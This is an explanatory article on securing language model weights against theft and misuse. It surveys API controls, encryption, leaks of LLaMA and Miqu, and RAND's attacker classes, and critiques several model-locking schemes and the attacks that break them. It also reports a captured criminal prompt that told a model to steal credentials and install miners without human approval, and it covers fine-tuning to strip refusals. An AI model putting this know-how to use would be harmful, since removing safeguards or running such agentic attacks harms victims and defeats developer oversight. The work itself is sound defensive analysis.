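# Encrypting or fine-tuning language models to prevent misuse: does hiding weights or outputs add real security?

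## What is hidden, and from whom

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code in reply to a request, or prompt. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a network can also help a criminal exploit it, so developers train their models to refuse some requests and monitor for abuse. Both precautions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to keep that control, or to limit the damage after losing it. A developer could encrypt the model, make it work only with a secret key, run it inside sealed hardware, train it so that a stolen copy is harder to misuse, or hide part of its output. How much protection each method gives depends on what it hides and from whom.

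### The weights and the interface

The weights are the part of a language model most worth stealing. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, described them as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model this way.

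Weights are very expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Prices have changed since, but a thief still avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND listed only two other things the thief needs: the computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into). The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

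After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This is one way they teach it to follow instructions and to decline dangerous ones. Fine-tuning works just as well for removing those refusals, and anyone who has the weights can do it. This is the standing worry about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". Some researchers think they can at least make the safeguards harder to remove, a property they call tamper resistance.

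Most of the leading commercial models run only on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Customers use them through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a prompt, the provider's computers run the model, and only the output comes back. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offers its most capable models to outsiders through an API to keep the weights and source code under control. An API also lets the provider require registration, log and limit requests, and run separate filters that check each prompt and answer. These controls all run on the provider's servers, outside the weights.

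### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Engineers distinguish data at rest (stored on a disk), in transit (moving between machines) and in use (loaded into memory while a processor computes on it).

Suppose an ordinary server stores a language model's weights on its disk in encrypted files. When the model starts up, the server requests the key from a key management system, decrypts the files and loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processors. The weights then stay there in plaintext (readable form) while the model runs, because an ordinary chip has to read the numbers to multiply them. Encryption therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the disk, but not from an intruder who takes full control of the running server or an employee with permission to fetch both the files and the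 key.

Encrypting files in storage and in transit is routine, but protecting weights while the model is running is much harder. The main candidates for this are enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

### Three routes to misuse

Someone who wants a capable model for a harmful purpose can use an account, steal the weights, or train an imitation.

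An account is the easiest form of access for an attacker to get. The attacker can sign up like any other customer or use someone else's login, which security researchers call LLMjacking. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of Financial Times reporting, relayed findings by Google's threat intelligence group that underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At 97% off, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the first login.

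Symantec, a security company, caught one such operation with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt. It instructed the model to scan for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them searches for reachable models, attempts with stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files. Because these attempts were made against a decoy, they are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. They do clearly show the motive, which is to make the victim pay and avoid an account ban by using a stranger's key.

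None of these people needs the weights, so encrypting the weights doesn't hinder them. A provider can hinder them if it notices the misuse. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A free replacement login makes a ban less of a setback, but the new login still connects to the same monitored servers. The exception is a hijacked model that a company runs on its own machines, where nobody may be monitoring its use.

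Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot ban their account, log their prompts or apply its external filters. The only safeguards left are the refusals that training put into the weights, and the thief can try to remove those by fine-tuning. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can add a filter for every paying customer, but it cannot patch or recall the stolen copy.

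In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for access. About a week after it began taking requests, a torrent (a file-sharing link) for the model's weights appeared on the forum 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dated the leak to 3 March. Vice called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

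The other case came in January 2024, when a model under the name "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may help a company trace a leak but did not stop people from running the model. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and the copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision to shrink the files. Even so, The Decoder reported that in users' first tests it mostly matched or beat the best model Mistral had openly released.

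Stronger encryption on the developers' own disks would not have made an obvious difference in either case. Both companies had deliberately given working copies to outsiders, and the Mistral leak came from one of them.

Publicly known thefts by hostile intruders are rarer still. Alper noted that few cases have come to light in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a 2026 Reuters report on US congressman Ro Khanna's request that five AI companies disclose every known attempt to access their weights illegally. The small number of known cases offers little reassurance, because RAND warned that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted also said that victims and governments had never made public the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of.

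An imitator can copy a model's behavior through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. This requires no break-in or insider. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the copying can strip out guardrails. The imitator ends up with a different set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original. Because the answers have to come through the provider's interface, the provider has a chance to spot the campaign while it is under way, a chance it no longer has once a thief has taken the weights themselves.

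### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from that same RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover. The list includes distillation and model extraction but excludes ordinary misuse of an account.

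Nevo and colleagues then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
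| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely to stop both |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

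The report scores how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Across the five classes, social engineering (tricking staff into giving up access) scores 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Bribes and cooperation score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. Vulnerabilities in the encryption or authentication of the access control system score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. These scores suggest that attackers would mostly go around encryption. The experts gave a criminal syndicate (OC3), for example, a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery and a 20 to 40% chance through attacks on the encryption or authentication.

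Success in these scores means completing a step that directly helps the attacker towards the weights, and the theft itself may take several more steps. The scores are for a hypothetical average technology company with only SL1 defences, so a well-defended laboratory should do better. They are rounded expert estimates gathered in 2024, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Nevo and colleagues listed social engineering among the attack vectors that could change very rapidly. In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, RAND kept the five attacker classes and identified 44 attack vectors.

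In Nevo and colleagues' security levels, SL1 includes best-effort encryption of the stored weights, access controls and an access log. SL2 adds a key management system and forbids moving weights over public or unencrypted channels. SL3 adds measures against insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues left out of the SL2 threat model despite calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It restricts who can access the weights and requires those people to use software that makes copying difficult. Protecting weights in use, through enclaves, becomes a benchmark measure only at SL4, with the qualification "when available". In their summary, however, they list it among the urgent priorities for AI companies, while conceding that it is harder to put in place than the others. They judged that protecting an internet-connected model against OC5 was not feasible at the time by any means.

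### A test for added security

Almost any obstacle will stop somebody, so asking whether a measure "works" is not enough. A developer can already encrypt its stored files and restrict access to them with ordinary products. Anything more elaborate should be judged by which attackers it hinders, at which step, and how much harder it makes their attack than those basic protections do.

If a developer that already does both encrypts the same files a second time and stores the second key in the same key management system, it gains almost no security. The burglar with the stolen disk already couldn't read the files, the intruder on the running server still finds plaintext in memory, and the employee who could fetch the first key can also fetch the second.

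It matters which step a measure makes harder, because a theft has several: reaching the files, obtaining the key, getting a copy out, making the copy run, and removing any refusals that training left in it. A measure may do nothing at the first four and still add weeks of work at the last. The added burden can be money, time, skill, computing power or the risk of getting caught, and attackers will accept it only if their alternatives are no easier. A fraudster who can buy a working login for $6 has no reason to steal terabytes of weights. Theft attracts people who want something they can't get with an account, such as unmonitored use or a model with its refusals removed, but for many purposes they too can use an open-weight model if one is good enough.

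A cost measured in a single experiment can also mislead, because the same attack costs some attackers far less than others. Nevo and colleagues gave the example of an estimate that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That may be close to the real price for a criminal gang (OC3). A state that keeps and reuses a stock of such tools (OC5) pays far less for each additional attack, so a security measure that is too expensive for the gang to defeat can still barely hinder the state.

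## Secret-key locks on small image classifiers, and the 2023 dispute about them

A model lock changes a model so that it works properly only with a secret key. Someone who copies the weights without the key should get only useless answers. Several research teams published such locks in 2020 and 2021, mainly to prevent commercial piracy, such as a company running a model without paying for a licence. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Madhav Malhotra reviewed four of these locks as possible defences against dangerous use and cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA as a real case of the problem. A commenter could not see what the locks added to ordinary encryption of the stored weights.

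All four teams tested their locks on image classifiers, networks that choose a label for a picture from a fixed list. They used small, standard picture collections, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square). Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. Most tests had ten possible labels, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

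### Shuffling the pixels

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, scrambled the network's input and left its design unchanged. Their program cuts a picture into square blocks and uses a secret key to choose one reordering, which it applies to the colour values in every block. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on scrambled CIFAR-10 pictures. A user therefore has to scramble each new picture with the same key before the network can classify it.

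| Block size in pixels | Right key | Wrong key | Unscrambled pictures | Forged key, after fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% | 46.45% |
| 4 × 4 | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% | 45.46% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% | 40.22% |

A ResNet-18 without the lock scored 95.45%. Larger blocks make the model less useful to a thief but also less accurate for the paying customer. Malhotra printed 94.26% instead of 92.26% for the right key with 4 × 4 blocks, which makes the customer's loss look like one percentage point when it is about three. The other accuracies in his table match the paper.

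Larger blocks also allow more keys. A 2 × 2 block holds 12 values (four pixels with three colour values each), which have about 479 million possible orders. A computer could test every order on a handful of pictures. A 4 × 4 block holds 48 values, with about 10^61 possible orders, which is far too many to try. But the attacker may not have to try them all. If a nearly correct order gives better accuracy than a completely wrong one, the attacker can start with a guess and improve it step by step. AprilPyone and Kiya raised this possibility and left it for later work, although they claim in their abstract that the lock resists brute-force attacks.

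The last column of the table shows results for a simulated thief who has the weights and 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. The thief makes up a new key, scrambles the pictures with it, and fine-tunes the model on them for 30 passes. Malhotra wrote that 2% of the dataset was enough to raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is right for the smallest blocks, but the gain is about 25 points for the larger ones. The thief still gets less than half the pictures right, compared with 87 to 95% for a customer with the key.

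Two comparisons would have made this test more informative. The first is fine-tuning the model on unscrambled pictures, on which the version with 2 × 2 blocks already starts at 34% accuracy. A real thief has no use for a forged key and would probably take this approach. The second is training a new network on the same 1,000 pictures. Without that result, nobody can tell whether the stolen weights helped the thief at all.

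Malhotra criticised all four papers for using small datasets and asked for tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) had already reported such a test for pixel shuffling, along with tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy with the right key again fell as the blocks grew, and accuracy with a wrong key fell much more.

### Encrypting every weight

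*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) encrypts the weights of a finished model, so the owner doesn't have to retrain it. It uses two parts of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most stored files and web traffic. The first is the key schedule, which expands one master key into a separate key for every weight. The second is the substitution box, a fixed, public table that replaces each possible byte with a different one.

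For example, suppose a weight is stored as the single byte 2A in hexadecimal and its key is 5C. In binary, these are 00101010 and 01011100. The lock first combines them with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the two bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result is 01110110, or 76 in hexadecimal. The substitution box then replaces 76 with 38, which the locked model stores.

Unlocking runs the same steps backwards. The inverse table turns 38 into 76, and XOR with 5C turns 76 back into 2A. With a wrong key, say 13, the last step gives 65, a different weight. A full-precision weight takes four bytes, so the program has to repeat this for each byte of every weight in the model.

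Deep-Lock uses parts of AES but is much weaker. It does one XOR and one substitution, whereas AES repeats those steps for at least ten rounds and mixes the bytes between them. Anyone who knows the original value of a weight can therefore work out its key. If 2A was encrypted to 38, looking up 38 in the inverse table gives 76, and XORing 76 with 2A gives the key, 5C. An attacker might know some original values if, for example, the owner built the model on a published one and left a few layers unchanged. Because the AES key schedule is reversible, a long enough run of recovered keys would also reveal the master key. Alam and colleagues did not explain how they stretched the schedule, which normally turns a 128-bit master key into 176 bytes, to cover more than a million weights. This supports Malhotra's complaint that the papers describe their methods too vaguely for others to check.

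Alam and colleagues locked three small networks, with 86,166 weights for MNIST, 180,438 for Fashion-MNIST and 1,250,858 for CIFAR-10. With the right key, each was as accurate as before. With 100 random wrong keys, the networks on average did no better than guessing. Alam and colleagues described the extra work of decryption as not significant for the two smaller networks and comparatively higher for the CIFAR-10 network. Malhotra wrote that the time to make a prediction "more than doubles", but did not mention that the extra work varied so much between the three.

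They also gave a simulated thief 10% of the training data, but fine-tuning the locked model on it never raised accuracy above guessing. A new network trained from scratch on 6,000 handwritten digits would normally do far better than that, so the thief would do best to delete the stolen weights and use only the stolen data. The test shows only that the locked weights were useless as a starting point, which is also true of any properly encrypted file.

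### Altering a few dozen weights

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, considered it too slow to encrypt every weight and looked for the few that matter most. Their program runs 300 labelled pictures through the model and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. For each weight *w* in a chosen layer, it then calculates the gradient ∂L/∂*w*, which is how quickly the loss *L* changes as that weight changes. It picks the weight with the largest gradient in absolute terms and adds

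0.07 × sign(∂L/∂*w*) × (largest weight in the layer − smallest weight in the layer).

This moves the weight by 7% of the layer's range, in the direction that increases the loss. The program keeps the new value within the layer's normal range so it doesn't stand out. It repeats the process until the loss passes a set threshold. The secret key is the list of altered positions and the amount added at each. A customer unlocks the model by subtracting those amounts.

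| Network and pictures | Weights altered | Accuracy before locking | Locked | After fine-tuning | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Fashion-MNIST | 23 of 329,677 | 91.01% | 10.36% | 51.14% | 56.28% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 47 of 850,864 | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 62.03% |
| AlexNet, German traffic signs | 48 of 23,398,080 | 94.85% | 6.94% | 61.66% | 63.92% |

In the adaptive attack, a thief who has read the paper but doesn't have the key follows the published procedure to guess which weights the owner altered, then undoes the likely changes. A third attack deleted the smallest weights in the hope of removing the altered ones, which left accuracy below 20%.

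Malhotra correctly reported that 23 to 48 altered weights cut accuracy by more than 80 points. He overstated the results when he wrote that an unauthorised user can reverse the lock by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning restored only roughly half to two thirds of the original accuracy. Xue and colleagues also overstated their results when they called the lock robust. They fine-tuned on a tenth of the test pictures (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and stopped after 100 passes, while accuracy was still rising. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 44% to 51% in the last ten passes. They also didn't try the obvious combination of undoing the likely changes and then fine-tuning.

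The speed advantage is small in practice. Their largest network takes up about 94 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and a modern processor with built-in AES instructions can encrypt or decrypt that in well under a second. To save this time, the owner leaves more than 99.99% of the weights in plaintext.

### Flipping signs inside the chip

In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), a framework that stores the key inside a special chip. The owner can publish the weights, but only customers with that chip can run the model properly.

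A neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. HPNN assigns a key bit *k*, either 0 or 1, to each protected neuron, whose output becomes

ReLU((−1)^*k* × (weighted inputs + bias)).

If the sum is 3 and the key bit is 0, the neuron passes on 3. If the key bit is 1, the chip flips the sum to −3 and the neuron passes on 0. The owner fixes the key before training, so training adjusts the weights to these flips. On an ordinary chip the flips don't happen, and the neurons that depend on them pass on the wrong numbers.

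*Older and Wiser* (2024) describes the hardware as modified multiply-and-accumulate units, the circuits in an AI accelerator that do the adding up. According to Malhotra, each unit applies a single key bit to every neuron it processes, so a chip may need fewer than a thousand key bits for a network with millions of neurons.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use lowered the model's accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 points, which Malhotra rounded to 70 to 80%. The more serious disagreement is about fine-tuning. Chakraborty and colleagues claimed that HPNN resists it, while Malhotra found it "very easy" to restore high accuracy with a small part of the original data. Alam and colleagues compared HPNN with their own lock and reported that an attacker with 10% of the training data could reach 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10.

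Those high scores don't show that the lock failed. Malhotra himself noted that a network starting from random weights ended up more accurate than one starting from the locked weights. The thief's good results in this test therefore came from the stolen data rather than the stolen weights.

A later attack did far more damage to HPNN. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has the published weights and one working chip. The attacker can't read the key from the chip but can give the chip chosen inputs and study its outputs. The researchers tested the attack on four types of network with three key lengths each, and recovered every bit of the key in all 12 cases. The fastest recovery took 0.18 seconds. The slowest, for a vision transformer with a 196-bit key, took just under two hours on one workstation.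 The attack needed none of the original training data.

An attacker who has the key does not need the special chip. Flipping the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as flipping the sign of its weights and bias, so the attacker can change the signs of the weights and biases directly and run the model on any computer.

Li and colleagues also found that a wrong key sometimes made almost no difference. A ResNet with a 196-bit key averaged 94.9% accuracy with random wrong keys, against 95.2% with the right one, whereas the original paper reported drops of 73 to 80 points. The set-up may explain the conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests each key bit controlled a single neuron, so in a large network most neurons worked normally whatever the key. They suggested that key bits in the accelerator's computing units would have a larger effect and might be harder to extract, and *Older and Wiser*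 and Malhotra describe the original design in similar terms. The attack breaks the version Li and colleagues built, but it is less certain to work on a chip that shares each bit among many neurons.

### The exchange under the review

The commenter first asked whom the locks were supposed to stop. If an untrusted user controls the device running the model, the commenter argued, the decrypted weights and the key must both be in the device's memory at some point, and the user can read them. The locks would then be no better than encrypting the weights while the model isn't running. The commenter suggested running the model inside an enclave instead, but didn't trust an enclave to stop a state attacker.

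Malhotra accepted much of this, agreeing that the weights had to be in memory and that the papers were vague about protecting the keys. But he saw the locks as an extra layer of defense that would limit the damage if someone got past an API or an enclave. He wrote that a state or a large company could probably defeat them, but a rogue hacker group might lack the knowledge or the money, so governments would have fewer and more predictable parties to regulate. He also pointed out that the commenter's objection did not apply equally to all four locks. Deep-Lock and AdvParams encrypt weights, but pixel shuffling and HPNN are meant to make even unencrypted weights useless to someone without the key.

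The locks add security only if they stop someone who can get past the encryption of the stored weights, such as an intruder on the running machine or an employee who can fetch the decryption key.

Deep-Lock's unlocking procedure restores the complete set of original weights, so an intruder can copy them by reading the memory while the model is answering a query, which on a busy server is most of the time. Alam and colleagues nevertheless claimed that Deep-Lock never leaves the unlocked model in memory, because it checks the key again for every query, whereas ordinary licensed software checks once and then stays unlocked. Alam and colleagues also proposed keeping the master key in a trusted platform module, a small security chip, and assumed that attackers could not get it out. That protects the key in storage, but the main processor still needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Malhotra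 listed as an advantage that the owner can easily replace a compromised key, but a new key doesn't affect copies that someone has already unlocked.

The commenter's criticism of AdvParams was, if anything, too mild. Like Deep-Lock, AdvParams fails against the intruder because the customer's machine has to subtract the changes before it can use the model. It also protects less than ordinary encryption against a thief who steals the disk. The thief gets nothing from an encrypted file, but gets 44 to 64% accuracy from an AdvParams file with some fine-tuning or a copy of the paper, neither of which requires a state's resources. An owner could also encrypt the AdvParams file, but then the encryption would provide nearly all the protection.

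Pixel shuffling is a better case for Malhotra. The weights stay as they are, and the only secret is the order of the pixels. If the same machine scrambles the pictures and runs the model, an intruder can take the key along with the weights, as the commenter noted. But if customers scrambled pictures on their own devices and sent only the results, an intruder on the server would find the weights and no key. The lock would then add protection that encrypting the stored file can't. How much is unclear, because the intruder could also collect scrambled pictures as they arrived. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and every block is shuffled the same way, so enough pictures might reveal the order. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test this. Each customer would also have to hold the key, so any one of them could leak it.

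The commenter's objection is weakest against HPNN. The owner publishes the weights in locked form, the chip flips the signs internally, and the user never has the key in readable memory. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes this as strong protection for the owner's property. But it depends on secure storage in every device, which, as *RBNN* (2021) points out, many cheaper phones are unlikely to have. Where that storage exists, a hacker who has the weights but no chip can't unlock the model, as Malhotra hoped. The attack by Li and colleagues instead assumes a customer with a working chip. Malhotra's main example of a model that can't rely on a distant server was a self-driving car, which has to react too quickly to wait for a reply. Every buyer of such a car would have both the weights and a chip to query.

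The commenter raised two other problems that apply to all four locks. A customer with a valid key can misuse the model without changing or stealing anything. A customer could also copy the locked model through distillation. Malhotra agreed that model stealing was an unsolved limitation.

Leaks are another problem for his argument about weaker attackers. He counted on the knowledge and money needed to break a lock as obstacles, but if one person who has both breaks it and posts the result, a hacker group that has neither can use it. If Meta had locked LLaMA, the researchers it shared the model with would have needed the key too, and any of them could have leaked both.

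## Encrypted and locked language models on a customer's machine

Some customers can't send their data to a developer's servers. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own machines, and a phone app may have to work without a connection. To serve these customers, the developer has to ship the weights to a computer it doesn't control. Most of the 2020 and 2021 locks failed in this setting because the machine needs readable weights to run the model, and the customer can copy them. Three designs from late 2025 address the same case. CryptoTensors encrypts the model file, Re-Key-Free holds back a small share of the weights, and LLA builds the key into the chip.

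### Encrypted models in phone apps

App developers were encrypting much smaller models years ago. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) unpacked Android apps and searched them for model files. It extracted 176 models from 71 apps but could analyse only 98, partly because some of the others were encrypted, so encryption helped against people who had only the files.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) describes an attack that extracts models from running apps, which have to decrypt them into memory. The researchers studied 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). Because developers reuse models, 347 apps had these same models with the same protection. The other 53 apps in the study aren't evidence that encryption works, since the researchers never got their models to run.

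Those figures are too old to give today's success rate, but the weakness remains. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google component on Android phones, explains that someone with full control of a phone can intercept an encrypted model as it loads. The loading code is fairly easy to find because most of this software is open source. The researchers recovered SafetyCore's own model without having to run it. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites the same weakness as a reason to move language models on phones into protected hardware. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on phone models, distinguishes attackers who can reach the stored model from those who can watch it run, and finds that existing defences offer only partial protection.

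### CryptoTensors: encrypting each tensor

Many developers publish language models in Safetensors, a file format that the AI platform Hugging Face introduced. The body of the file holds the weights in tables called tensors, and a header lists each tensor's name, shape and position. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to this format. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with one master key and stores the encrypted keys in the header. Unlike Deep-Lock, it uses the full AES cipher. A digital signature reveals any tampering with the header.

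The header also contains a licence policy, a set of rules about where the model may run. The loading program checks some of these rules on the customer's machine. A remote key service can hold the master key and check other rules before releasing the key. The table shows how one model moves from the file into memory.

| Step | What happens | What becomes readable on the customer's machine |
|---|---|---|
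| 1 | The loader reads the header and checks its signature | Tensor names, shapes and licence rules |
| 2 | The loader checks the local rules | Nothing more |
| 3 | The loader sends the header and details of the machine to the key service, which checks its own rules and returns the master key | The master key |
| 4 | The software running the model asks for a tensor, and the loader decrypts that tensor's key | The tensor's key |
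| 5 | The loader decrypts the tensor into ordinary memory and keeps it there for later use | The tensor's weights |
| 6 | The loader copies the tensor to the software, which moves it to the AI chip | Further copies of the weights |

A thief who has only the file would have to break AES, so the developer could safely publish it. An administrator of the customer's machine can take the master key from step 3 and decrypt the whole file elsewhere, and can copy the weights themselves from step 5. Giving each tensor a separate key doesn't help, because the master key opens all of them. Zhu and colleagues' threat model covers an attacker who has the file but no keys, so they don't claim to stop the administrator. They also leave the protection of the key service and key distribution out of scope.

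The loader is ordinary software, so a dishonest customer could also rewrite it to skip the local rules. The key service's rules are harder to evade, but the service relies on details that the machine sends. Those details are hard to fake only if the policy requires attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the code it is running.

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. In vLLM, a popular program for running such models, encryption raised the loading time of the largest from about 8 seconds to 112. Once loaded, the model is no longer encrypted, so it wrote text at practically the same speed as the ordinary version, 42.9 tokens a second against 43.1. Decryption accounts for little of the loading delay. For a tensor of about 300 megabytes, it took 14% of the time, and copying and repackaging the data took nearly all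 the rest.

The format also lets a company encrypt only some tensors, such as those that contain its own fine-tuning. Encrypting 10% of the tensors in the 8-billion-weight model made saving the file take about 5% longer. Zhu and colleagues wrote that this can achieve "strong confidentiality guarantees", but they measured only time and memory, not what a thief could do with the unencrypted 90%.

### Re-Key-Free: withholding the largest weights

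Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, did measure how well a model works when a small part of it is missing. Their lock removes some of the weights and uses them as the key. It is therefore not a key in the cryptographic sense but a list of positions and values:

κ = {(*i*, *v*ᵢ) : *i* ∈ *S*}

Here *S* is the set of protected positions, and *v*ᵢ is the weight that belongs at position *i*.

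To locate these positions, the program adds up each neuron's weights, ignoring minus signs, and selects the 5% of neurons with the highest totals in each layer. For example, a neuron with the weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4 has a total of 2.5. If that puts it in the top 5%, its weights go into the key with their positions, perhaps as (17, 0.9), (18, −1.2) and (19, 0.4). The program locks the model by setting the weights in those three positions to zero and unlocks it by writing the original values back. The whole process requires no retraining or data.

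Wang and colleagues used BERT, a small language model, to sort news stories into four categories. Removing the key cut its accuracy from 87.2% to 25.3%, about as good as guessing. For an image model with 100 possible labels, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 1.2%.

Re-Key-Free's main advance over older locks is that the owner can update a model without unlocking it. If the owner of a model locked with AdvParams fine-tunes all its weights for a new task, the training repairs the damage done by the lock, and the model works without the key. Re-Key-Free fine-tunes only the weights in the key and freezes the rest, so the frozen weights do not adapt to working without the key. The owner can then send customers a new key instead of a new model. Wang and colleagues compared Re-Key-Free with AdvParams and two other locks, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, which also hold back or disable selected weights. They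 locked an image network trained on handwritten digits, then adapted it to three other collections. The table gives the network's accuracy without the key, then with the key in brackets.

| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% (93.07%) | 91.80% (94.27%) | 87.01% (87.35%) |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% (93.07%) | 93.40% (94.27%) | 86.20% (87.35%) |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% (93.07%) | 80.07% (94.27%) | 76.26% (87.35%) |
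| Re-Key-Free | 10.01% (92.60%) | 10.00% (91.26%) | 1.02% (88.88%) |

This is good evidence that the lock survives the owner's updates, but not that it resists theft, because a thief wouldn't choose to train only the missing weights and then delete them again. In a separate test, a simulated thief who fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20% of the training data reached at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. This test has the same weakness as Deep-Lock's, because a new network trained on that much data (12,000 pictures for Fashion-MNIST) would normally do far better.

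The mathematics doesn't prove that the lock works either, so the case for it depends on the experiments. Wang and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much a network's output varies, and showed that zeroing a fraction α of the weights in each of *L* layers shrinks the main term of that bound to at most (1 − α)^*L* of its former size. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, that is 54%. Halving the variation needn't make a classifier useless, because shrinking every label's score by the same proportion doesn't change which label scores highest.

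Authorised customers sometimes lose accuracy too. When Wang and colleagues adapted DeBERTa, another text classifier, to judge the sentiment of tweets, it scored 66.2% with key-only training and 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. They nevertheless called the two kinds of training "indistinguishable" on every model they tested.

Wang and colleagues tested no model that writes text, and suggested that the important weights in such models may be more spread out. The size of the key would also be a problem. For a language model with 8 billion weights, a key covering 5% of them would contain 400 million values, or 800 megabytes at two bytes each. They want to keep the key in an enclave, but put the secure memory typically available at around 10 megabytes. If the key has to go into ordinary memory, the customer can copy it, as with CryptoTensors.

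### LLA: a secret shuffle inside the chip

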